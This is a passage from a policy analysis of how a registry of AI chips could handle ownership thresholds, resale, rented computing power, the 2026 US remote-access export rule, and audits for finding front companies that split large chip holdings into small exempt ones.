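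The worldwide licence requirement went too, so in much of the world a small buyer no longer needs an exemption. The new rule instead requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the countries that the US already restricted before 2025. The first four were on Burga's list. Burga would have let a company there buy 200 H100s a year freely, but under the new rule the buyer's nationality matters more than the size of the order. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States don't need the licence, provided that the exporter reports the sales. (The rule also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, and there it does use a size threshold.)

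This change makes ownership more important. Under LPP, a company that hid its owner could gain 1,700 chips a year. In Singapore, a company that passed as the subsidiary of an American firm could now avoid the licence requirement for an order of any size.

### Ultimate parents, percentages and beneficial owners

A registry that totals chips by owner has to define who counts as the owner. One option is to follow the chain of companies up to the ultimate parent, as LPP did. This is fairly easy for an ordinary business group, which already knows its subsidiaries and usually lists them in its accounts.

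Even this test has caused confusion. US rules require a licence for advanced chips sold to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever that company is located, and BIS had to confirm this on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement, though officials disagreed about whether there was a gap.

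The test can also fail when no parent company exists. If one person directly owns ten companies, each could claim to be its own ultimate parent. The law therefore has to require tracing ownership to people as well as companies.

Another option is to count a company's chips as belonging to anyone who owns a large enough share of it. The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign firms in which they owned at least 50 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule after six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. Until then, restrictions generally apply only to listed companies and not to their legally distinct affiliates, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

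Any fixed percentage gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose someone owns 49 per cent of ten companies, each with 16 H100s, and ten friends hold the other shares. The table shows how many of the 160 chips would count as that person's under different rules.

| Counting rule | H100s counted |
|---|---|
| Owner of 50 per cent or more | 0 |
| Owner of 25 per cent or more | 160 |
| In proportion to the share owned | 78 |
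| Whoever really controls the companies | 160, if officials can prove it |

Laws against money laundering often set the ownership threshold at 25 per cent. That would work here, but someone who owned 24 per cent of a company would escape it. Counting chips in proportion to each owner's share would close that gap, but it would also put many passive investors on the register, because a pension fund with 2 per cent of a large cloud company could be counted as owning thousands of chips. A sensible compromise might be to count all of a company's chips for anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it or controls it in some other way.

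The last row of the table is the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls a company. This is the right target for a registry, but also the hardest to establish. A nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf, can sign a form falsely claiming to be the true owner. If the company is in a country that doesn't check such claims, officials may have only the signature as evidence. They would have to look for other links between companies, such as shared money, premises or staff, or a pattern in sellers' records.

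Counting by ownership can also combine chips that are used separately. An investment fund might own 60 per cent of twelve startups that each have 16 H100s for their own products. Together they have 192, but no startup can use another's machines. The fund could file a single list for all twelve, which would take little work and would show officials who could order the companies to work together. But it would be unreasonable to treat the startups as one cluster in every respect.

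Checking ownership can also miss connections between companies. BIS acknowledged in the Diffusion Rule that one party may own a data centre's chips while others run the building or use the computing power. A financier could lend ten independent companies the money for 16 H100s each and take all the computing time as repayment. Each company would truthfully report a different owner, but the financier would have all 160 chips to use. Only a rule about control or joint use would count those chips together.

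### Resale and second-hand chips

An ownership check made at the time of sale goes out of date when the buyer transfers the chips. LPP did not cover transfers within a country, so a recipient would have needed separate permission to sell its chips to another company there. But LPP's reporting duties ended once the chips arrived, so BIS would not have learned about the sale unless someone told it.

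The problem would be worse in a registry that leaves out small holders altogether. If one exempt laboratory sells its server to another exempt user, neither has an entry to update. Someone could buy old servers from 200 laboratories as they replaced their equipment and accumulate 3,200 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A dishonest buyer could fail to register on passing the threshold, and the first sellers would have no reason to suspect anything.

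Requiring a report for every resale, even between exempt users, would close much of this gap. The seller would give the chips' identifiers and the buyer's name, and the registry would add up each buyer's purchases. The form could take two minutes to fill in, and most small owners would need it only when they replaced a machine. Compliance would still be patchy among hobbyists who sell cards online, so a regulator could make auction sites and used-server dealers responsible for reporting, since they handle many sales and are easier to reach.

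Someone can also buy a company and leave its chips where they are, in the company's name. A registry that tracked only hardware would not record the change of owner. Registered companies could report a new owner as they would a new chip. When an exempt company is sold, the buyer would have to report it, since only the buyer knows how many other small companies it already owns.

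## Renting computing power instead of owning chips

A developer can train a large model without owning any chips. Compute providers, which are companies that own or operate AI chips, rent out computing power by the hour. A registry of owners would list the provider but not its customers. Renting can also let a developer finish training much sooner. Someone who spent about $500,000 on 16 H100s would need two years to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a customer could rent 1,000 H100s and finish the same run in 12 days for about $560,000.

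A registry that exempts small owners also needs a rule for how much computing power someone may rent before anybody has to report it. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 sets that limit at about 758 H100s, but only for customers from China and certain other countries.

### Owner, operator, tenant and end user

Up to four parties can share responsibility for one set of chips. Suppose a finance company owns 4,000 H100s. A data-centre operator houses and maintains them, a cloud startup rents all of them on a long contract, and an AI developer rents 1,000 from the startup. A registry of owners would list the finance company, whose staff may never have seen the chips, but not the developer, the only one of the four training a model.

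Chinese AI companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI firms. Those firms would have needed a US licence to buy the chips, even through a Malaysian subsidiary, but they could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement to November 2023.

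A government could place the reporting duty on any of the four parties.

| Party | What it can report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Number, type and location of the chips | May not know who uses them |
| Operator | Which machines are in the building, their power use and their network traffic | May not know the tenant's customers |
| Tenant | Customers' names, payments and hours of use | Doesn't know what they rent elsewhere |
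| End user | Total use from all sources, and its purpose | May lie, or be in another country |

Placing the duty on chip owners costs the least, because chips change owners much less often than they change customers. Only the end user can report its total use, but a registry that relied on users would depend on the honesty of the people it is meant to check. The company that sells the computing time is in a better position because it has a contract with the customer and a record of payments, and can cut off access.

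It would probably be best to require owners to register chips, sellers of computing time to report large customers, and those customers to declare what they rent elsewhere. If the law named all four parties without saying what each must report, each could assume that another had filed the report.

### Customer checks and chip-hours

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers check the identity of customers who use a lot of computing power, much as banks check theirs. Providers already collect most of the figures needed to measure this use, because they bill by chip type and by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). They can convert hours on different chips to a common unit based on speed, so that an hour on a GB200 processor counts as about 2.5 H100-hours.

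Chip-hours also convert into FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 280,000 H100-hours, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million.

The check works only if it adds up each customer's use over time. A customer who rents 320 H100s would not look unusually large on any one day, but could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. If the count restarted every January, the customer could begin in July and stay below the limit in both years. A total for the previous twelve months, updated daily, would prevent this.

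Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. How much time these give depends on how many chips the customer rents at once. Here is how the warnings would fall for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| H100s rented | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58 days | 94 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 5.8 days | 9.4 days | 11.7 days |
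| 100,000 | 14 hours | 22 hours | 28 hours |

The provider has more than three weeks after the second warning to ask what a customer using 1,000 chips is doing, but less than six hours if the customer is using 100,000, and those hours could easily fall overnight. For large rentals, the provider should therefore check the size of the booking as well as metered use. A contract for 10,000 H100s for a month is 7.2 million chip-hours, so the provider knows at signing that the customer could cross the threshold.

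Billing data do not show how customers use the chips. A company that uses 1,000 H100s to answer its customers' questions would set off the same warnings as one that uses them to train a model. Some customers also reserve chips and leave them idle. The total computing power billed is best treated as an estimate of the largest training run the customer could have completed, and as a reason to ask what the customer did with the chips.

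Checking every customer this thoroughly would be excessive. Sixteen H100s running all year provide about 140,000 chip-hours, so a rule for renters could start at that level to match a 16-chip threshold for owners. A student who rented eight H100s for a weekend would use 384 chip-hours, less than 0.3 per cent of that amount. The provider would need the student's name and a working payment card, but no ownership information.

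Some US rules already require customer checks. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The list includes users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. But it covers only intended users, and a provider's customers can change every week, so a registry would need updates after the chips arrive.

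### Marketplaces and subletting

Small owners can also rent out their chips. On online marketplaces, owners list machines they aren't using and strangers rent them by the hour. If 200 owners each listed 16 H100s, none would exceed a 16-chip registration threshold, but one customer could rent all 3,200 chips.

The owners may know nothing about each other, and each may see only an anonymous job. The marketplace has a fuller record because it matches customers to machines and takes the payments. The law could treat the marketplace as a compute provider and count every chip it offers, regardless of who owns it. A marketplace offering 3,200 H100s would then have to register even if it owned none of them, and the 200 owners could stay exempt.

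This doesn't work for marketplaces that run on a blockchain and identify customers only by account codes. A regulator could let small owners keep their exemption only if they rent out their chips through a registered marketplace or record their customers' names themselves. Some owners would ignore this condition, but a customer who wanted thousands of chips would have to find a great many such owners.

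Subletting hides users in a similar way. Suppose eight resellers each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, and one developer rents all 4,000 from them. The chips are in one building, probably with fast links between them. The data centre's accounts and invoices show eight customers with 500 chips each. Each reseller knows the developer's name but sees only the 500 chips it sublets.

Resellers would therefore need to have the same duties as any other provider. The registry might then count the same chips twice. If a data centre reports 500 chips rented to a reseller and the reseller reports the same 500 rented to a developer, the registry might record 1,000. To avoid this, the reseller could quote the number of its contract with the data centre in its report, and the registry would assign the chip-hours to the last customer in the chain.

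The line between renting chips and buying a service is not always clear. Someone who sends questions to a chatbot uses a provider's chips but can't choose what software they run, so there is little reason to count that person as a renter. Counting only customers who choose the software would exclude most services of this kind. Fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads data and the provider trains the model, fall in between. Because the provider runs the training, it can report directly how large the training was.

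### Splitting a rental across providers

A customer who knows about the checks can split the work among several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) compares this to structuring, which means breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. The paper argues that a well-placed threshold would force such a customer to use more than ten providers.

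The number of providers a customer needs to avoid being reported depends on the reporting threshold. If officials worry about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and providers report customers who reach 10²⁵, a customer has to split the run among at least eleven providers to stay below the threshold at each. If providers report only at 5 × 10²⁵, three are enough. The argument therefore holds only when the reporting threshold is no more than a tenth of the run that officials want to detect.

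Early warnings would further raise the number of providers a customer needs to avoid detection if providers had to send the warnings to the government. A customer dividing a 10²⁶ FLOP run among 11 providers would reach 91 per cent of the threshold at each, and all 11 would already have sent warnings at 50 and 80 per cent. The customer would need 13 providers to stay below 80 per cent and 21 to stay below 50 per cent. If the warnings went only to the customer, they would mainly help it time its move to another provider.

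Needing more than ten providers was a stronger deterrent in 2024, before Covenant-72B combined that many sites over the internet. However, that run used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost by adding sites, the customer in this example would still need 1.8 times as much computation and about 18 providers instead of eleven. At $2 a chip-hour, the bill would rise from about $56 million to nearly $100 million.

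That would put off a startup, but probably not a government or a very rich company. Well over ten companies rent out AI chips, so finding enough of them wouldn't be difficult. The customer would have to sign 18 contracts and pass 18 identity checks, any of which might raise suspicion, but each provider would see an ordinary customer below the limit. So today the ten-provider argument supports information sharing between providers more than it supports the view that they don't need to share.

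### What shared reporting would need

Suppose a customer uses 40 per cent of the permitted chip-hours at one provider, 35 per cent at another and 30 per cent at a third. None of the three providers would have a reason to send even the first warning. A registry that received all three figures would find that the customer had used 105 per cent of the limit.

Adding up the figures requires matching those that belong to the same customer. Names are unreliable because companies abbreviate and translate them, and unrelated companies can have similar ones. Financial regulators already use a 20-character code called the legal entity identifier, and companies that hold one generally report their parent companies too. Providers could require the code from any company that rents more than a certain number of chip-hours. A customer who rented through several companies would have several codes, so the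 registry would also have to combine the figures for companies with the same owner.

Individuals are harder to match without intruding on their privacy. Replacing each passport number with a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from it, would not hide the number well, because there are so few possible passport numbers that a computer could calculate every fingerprint and look up the match. A safer method is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a total without revealing their own figures. The registry could then learn a customer's name only if that customer's total exceeded the threshold. Every provider would have to run compatible software, which small providers might struggle to do.

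Companies also have secrets to protect. A sudden rise in a startup's chip-hours can reveal that it is about to train a new model, and its provider may also be a competitor. The registry should therefore not show one provider what a customer rents from another. Officials could ask the customer directly, and the registry could delete monthly figures once they are too old to count towards the total.

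None of these measures cover providers in countries that don't take part. Even among participating countries, if a customer split a run evenly among four providers in each of three countries, each national registry would record only a third of it. Countries would have to share customers' totals, or at least the names of customers who had used a large part of the limit in one country.

### How the November 2026 rule works

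Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore give customers remote access to chips it would have needed a licence to ship to them. BIS (2026) presented its new rule on remote access as a way to stop companies from using rentals in third countries to get around the limits on chips.

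The rule leaves much of the old position in place. It controls what happens to the chips but does not require a licence for the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. That limit is equal to 758 H100s, or slightly more than four GB200 racks. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

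The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. A customer renting 758 H100s would be just under the limit and could complete about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4. A limit in chip-hours would distinguish a year's rental from a weekend's.

The total can cover more than one site. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in each of two such data centres, the total is 1,000 and the supplier needs a licence. The firm advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count their chips together. It also suggests they consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from the rest.

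BIS's explanation leaves some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. In one place it refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity", and in another to computing power supplied to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in one data centre. Their combined use would put the data centre over the limit, but none of them would come close to it alone.

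To apply the rule, a data centre has to find out who owns or controls each customer. A company in Munich that rents 900 H100s is covered if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. BIS expects data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a post on a trade-law site about the matching rule for buyers, similarly advises exporters to look for their customers' ultimate beneficial owners. The rule for data centres also covers "direct or indirect access", which should include renting through a reseller.

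The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. For example, a data centre in Portugal might buy 2,000 H100s for European customers and, a year later, want to rent 900 of them to the company in Munich. That would be a change of use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would require the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, they would need one even if they had no part in the original export. It would help the three parties to agree in their contract who will apply for the licence.

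The rule also removes an exemption that US export law often gives to foreign-made products containing only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers can't rely on this exemption when they know that a data centre will use the chips in a way the rule restricts. Those suppliers therefore can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server.

Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they keep serving them without one, they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

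There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and videos. BIS considers these a smaller security threat. The exception depends on what the chips are used for, which billing data don't show. A social media company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model at night. The data centre would need evidence from the customer about the work, or permission to monitor it.

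The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*) and applies only to the separate licence for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia would still seem to need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer.

### What the rule leaves uncounted

The table shows the gaps by comparing different ways a developer can rent chips. The developer is Chinese unless stated otherwise, and the last column covers only the rule on remote access.

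| Arrangement | Total H100s | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in one data centre | 700 | No |
| 500 in each of two linked data centres | 1,000 | Yes |
| 500 in each of two separate data centres | 1,000 | Probably not |
| 700 from each of ten unrelated providers | 7,000 | Probably not |
| 1,000 through a reseller | 1,000 | Yes, if the supplier knows |
| 5,000 in a data centre in the United States | 5,000 | No |
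| 5,000 abroad, rented by a Canadian developer | 5,000 | No |

The linkage test depends on how the data centres are connected, but a customer can connect them itself. With low-communication training, a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and exchange updates over the internet. Ignoring efficiency losses, the 7,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under six months. The government might argue that this makes the data centres "linked", since the definition includes digital links, but the customer could reply that the providers do not balance workloads or replicate data between them. Even if the government won, the rule would apply to a provider only if it knew about the others.

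"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider can't simply refuse to look. But a provider that made reasonable enquiries and received false answers might not have broken the rule. Requiring customers to declare their other rentals would help, because a false declaration would itself be an offence. An honest provider could also rely on the declaration.

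A provider could also try to avoid having its sites added together by cutting the links between them. Two separate data centres with 500 H100s each would probably count separately, although the customer would have almost as much useful computing power as before. Adding up everything that a provider and its affiliates rent to one customer, wherever the chips are, would be simpler to apply and harder to avoid, but it would still miss customers who use several providers. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

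The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover data centres in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Closing this gap may take legislation. The House of Representatives has passed a remote-access bill, RASA, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought it likely to move forward. They support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

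The rule is aimed at particular countries, so leaving out the Canadian developer in the last row isn't a gap. But it does mean the rule can't serve as a register of large renters. A registry would have to cover large customers from every country and leave out small ones.

Early reactions to the rule suggest that small Chinese customers may lose access too, even though it exempts them. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. To use the exemption safely, an operator has to trace each customer's owners and track the customer's total use. For a customer that rents 20 chips, that work may cost more than the rental earns. A registry could avoid this by requiring only basic identity checks below the limit and protecting operators who carried them out honestly.

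Manufacturers have started to impose their own conditions. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips must prove where the chips are. This should make it harder for a provider to pass chips on secretly, but a customer in Beijing can still use a chip that is correctly located in Johor.

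## Checking exemptions with sales records, audits and inspections

A user seeking an exemption claims that it holds a certain number of chips and that it holds no others. An inspector can check the first claim by counting the declared chips, but no inspection of those chips can prove the second, because the other chips could be anywhere and in anyone's name. To check the second claim, officials have to look for evidence elsewhere, mainly in sales records, production totals, bank records and what insiders know.

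Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats checking that a declaration is correct as a separate task from checking that it is complete.

Suppose 10,000 users are exempt under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and 100 of them are fronts for one project, with 16 H100s each. Together the fronts have 1,600 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks. A user picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being a front. If an inspector finds exactly the declared number of chips, the chance is still about 1 per cent, because a front would pass this test as easily as an honest user.

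Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres with few AI chips from monitoring, using owners' reports and inspections to confirm the chip counts. They warn that distributed training would undermine this, because inspectors could confirm the size of every site and still miss a training run spread across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

### Four ways to grant an exemption

The way a law grants exemptions determines what evidence officials have to work with later.

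| Type of exemption | What the user does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nothing | None |
| Self-certified | Signs a statement that its total holding is below the threshold | A signature, which can make a false claim an offence in itself |
| Notified with a number | Gives the registry its name, address and holding, and receives an exemption number | A list of exempt users and what they said they held |
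| Confirmed by the seller | Quotes its number whenever it buys chips, and the seller reports the sale | A second record, from another party, of the quantity, date and serial numbers |

An automatic exemption is the easiest for honest users, but officials can't audit a random sample of exempt users without a list of who they are. Self-certification helps more in court than in detection. If each user keeps its own statement instead of filing it, officials still have no list, and they will read the statement only after they suspect something.

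A notification gives officials a list to draw from, but it relies on the user's own figures. Someone with 16 H100s who buys 16 more from another dealer can leave them out. When sellers confirm their sales, the registry catches this by adding up every sale made under the same exemption number. It doesn't catch the 100 fronts, because each has its own number and an accurate sales record.

The strictest type would be excessive if applied to every purchase. A reasonable compromise is to automatically exempt anyone who holds no more than one H100-equivalent, and to require an exemption number and seller reports for everyone else below the threshold. The automatic exemption would cover nearly all private individuals, and its limit matches the point at which governments would start monitoring sales under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

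### Reports from sellers

When sellers report sales, buyers may have to do almost nothing. The seller files the chip model, the serial numbers and the buyer's exemption number, and the registry keeps a running total for each buyer. A laboratory might buy eight H100s from one dealer in March and eight from another in September without the registry contacting it. If it ordered a 17th, the registry would notify the laboratory that it now had to register.

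Officials can check sellers more easily than buyers because there are fewer sellers and their stock should match their records. If a distributor received 5,000 chips and reported selling 4,600, an inspector should find 400 in the warehouse. Officials can also pose as customers and, for example, ask a dealer to split an order between two names. Scher and colleagues rate such sting operations as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, where most other methods work less well.

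Gaming cards need a lighter system. A shop could keep the order number for each card and report to the registry only if officials asked. Aarne and Petrie suggest that officials could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. This check would expose a distributor that had sold 2,000 cards to one buyer and recorded them as 2,000 retail sales, unless it had also forged the receipts.

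### Chip accounting

Sales records make it possible to balance the books for all chips of a given model:

chips made = registered + exempt + scrapped + missing

Suppose factories have made one million chips, owners have registered 900,000 and officials have confirmed that 40,000 were scrapped. If sellers have to register the stock in their warehouses, the 900,000 includes it, and the other 60,000 chips are either exempt or missing. If exempt users report nothing, officials can't tell whether those users hold all 60,000 or hold 50,000 while smugglers have the rest.

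A survey could estimate how many chips exempt users hold, but the more they hold, the more could go missing within the survey's margin of error. With a margin of 10 per cent, 6,000 chips could disappear undetected from an exempt stock of 60,000. If they were H100s, that would be nearly enough for two clusters that could each finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. With an exempt stock of 6,000, only 600 could disappear undetected. To keep the possible error within one such cluster of 3,200 H100s, exempt users could hold no more than 32,000 chips, or 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimated world total. Seller reports largely avoid this problem because they count the chips instead of estimating the number from a survey.

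Owners could also remove working chips from the registry by falsely reporting them as scrapped. If owners reported 50,000 failed chips a year and one report in ten were false, 5,000 working chips would drop out of the registry each year. The draft treaty requires certified destruction and bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. For small users, paying for broken chips might work better than requiring paperwork. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give a laboratory a reason to hand one in instead of selling it online.

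A refundable deposit could do something similar for working chips. If the manufacturer paid 5 per cent of the price, or $1,250 on a $25,000 chip, the current owner could claim $250 a year for five years by confirming the serial number. Smugglers would willingly give up the money, but officials could use the unclaimed deposits to identify which chips to look for. Some of those chips would belong to honest owners who had forgotten to claim.

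Officials can also check the records by sampling chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes verifying the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose officials draw 1,000 serial numbers from a list of a million and can't find ten of the chips. They could estimate that about 10,000 of the million are missing, with a plausible range of roughly 5,000 to 18,000. The paper suggests that small users could be exempt from these checks. That would leave out the group whose holdings are least certain, so it seems better to include them but ask for less, such as a photograph of the serial number or a remote location check.

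However well this works, it finds only missing chips. It would not find the project behind the 1,600 H100s in the example, because each chip is at the address in the seller's report.

### A census of existing chips

The registry also needs an initial count of chips already sold. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials would then compare these sales with what owners declare and follow up on any differences.

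Chips held outside the large cloud companies would be slow to trace, because the records often end with a reseller that has closed or a server that has changed hands twice. If a census required only large owners to report, exempt chips would be indistinguishable from missing ones. Even exempt users would therefore have to declare their chips once. A short amnesty would encourage owners with incomplete paperwork to come forward.

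Aarne and Petrie accept that perfect coverage would be very difficult, particularly because a government could press companies to falsify their records. They expect the amount of unaccounted-for computing power to shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That may be optimistic for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and a census outside China could only record these as missing.

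A registry could keep separate records for chips made before and after it began. The older records might never account for every chip, but the registry could track newer chips from the factory, so any newer chip it couldn't account for would be a recent loss worth investigating. The missing older chips would also matter less each year as they failed or became too slow to be useful.

### How many audits officials would need

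To find fronts among exempt users, officials can audit some of them at random. The chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − s × k/N)ⁿ

where N is the number of exempt users, k is the number that belong to one hidden project, n is the number of audits and s is the chance that an audit of a front recognises it as one. The result for 300 audits in the example goes like this:

1. The chance that a randomly chosen user is a front is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 per cent.
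2. If auditors always recognise a front, the chance that all 300 audits miss the project is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. They find it 95 per cent of the time.
3. If auditors recognise only one front in five, each audit has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 300 miss is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, so they find the project only 45 per cent of the time.

Officials would need about 1,500 audits to get back to 95 per cent. The table shows the chance of finding a project if officials audit 300 of 10,000 users. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a project would need at least five fronts under a threshold of 758 H100-equivalents, or 200 under a threshold of 16.

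| Number of fronts | s = 1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 95% | 45% | 14% |
| 200 | More than 99% | 70% | 26% |

A low threshold therefore makes audits more effective. With five fronts, even perfect auditors would probably miss the project.

Aarne and Petrie use the same kind of calculation for tampered hardware. If testers examine one finished device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a laboratory can find the physical defect in a tampered chip, whereas a front company's chips are normal, so s is likely to be much lower for front companies.

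The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of recognising a front. In practice, one organiser would probably use the same lawyers and cover story for all 100 fronts. Suppose auditors have a 20 per cent chance of being able to see through that story, and that if they can, they recognise every front they visit. Three hundred audits would then find the project only 19 per cent of the time, and no number of audits could raise this above 20 per cent. Changing the questions from year to year would help more than repeating the same audit.

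### Recognising common control

Doubling s does as much good as doubling the number of audits, and it is probably cheaper. Counting the chips more carefully doesn't raise s. An auditor should spend a few minutes on the count and the rest of the visit finding out who controls the machines. The auditor should ask who paid for them, who pays for the electricity, who holds the administrator passwords and who receives the results.

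Checks can start with how a company paid for its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000, so a company with no customers must have another source of money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, only as a supplement to stronger methods because people can forge documents. It adds that forgery is harder when employees can report it. A bigger problem with auditing small users is that a genuine startup also has no revenue and relies on outside funding. Bank records are therefore more useful for linking two companies than for showing that one of them is suspicious.

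The paper also suggests asking whether an organisation's stated activities make sense. A hospital that uses 16 H100s to analyse scans is plausible, but a small furniture importer with the same equipment would need to explain what it uses the chips for.

Some links appear only when auditors compare two fronts, for instance if the same person lent money to both. In the example, 300 audits have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one front, but only an 80 per cent chance of including two or more. Auditing one front can be enough if the registry already holds a few facts about every exempt user, such as its address, its supplier and the name on the payment. Officials can then compare that front with all 10,000 entries.

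The same facts can help officials choose whom to audit. Fronts have a reason to hold as many chips as the exemption allows, so an unusual number of new companies with exactly 16 H100s would merit a check. Suppose officials use the registry's data to flag 1,000 unusual users, including 30 of the 100 fronts. Auditing 300 of the 1,000 would find the project 84 per cent of the time with s = 0.2, compared with 45 per cent for random audits. Officials should still choose some users at random, because an organiser who learned the warning signs would avoid them.

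Most suspicions would be wrong. An honest laboratory in a science park could easily share an address and an accountant with its neighbours. If one honest user in a hundred looked like a front, 300 random audits would produce about three false alarms and, with s = 0.2, an average of 0.6 genuine discoveries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding to ambiguous findings in stages, first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. With a small user, the request for clarification should usually be made by phone.

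### How detectability falls with size

Officials could search for clusters directly instead of starting from a list of users. Scher and colleagues judge that this gets much harder as clusters get smaller. The table gives their assessment and the methods they rate as very useful for a government searching its own territory. It omits mandatory reporting, which they rate as very useful at every size shown.

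| H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Supply-chain records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Supply-chain records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Supply-chain records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Inspections, interviews, paying owners to hand over chips, stings, black-market monitoring |
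| 16 | Challenging | Paying owners to hand over chips, stings, black-market monitoring |

For large data centres, the paper suggests visiting every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to disguise one. No similar method works for two servers in a back office. The remaining methods for small clusters depend on people and transactions, so good sales data helps officials more than good satellites do.

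These judgements are the paper's own estimates and are not based on field trials. They also apply to each site separately. A project with 3,200 H100s in one building falls between the second and third rows, but if it splits them evenly among 200 sites, every site falls in the last row.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. The draft treaty borrows the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its executive council would have to approve such inspections. If the council's consensus rule applies to them, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

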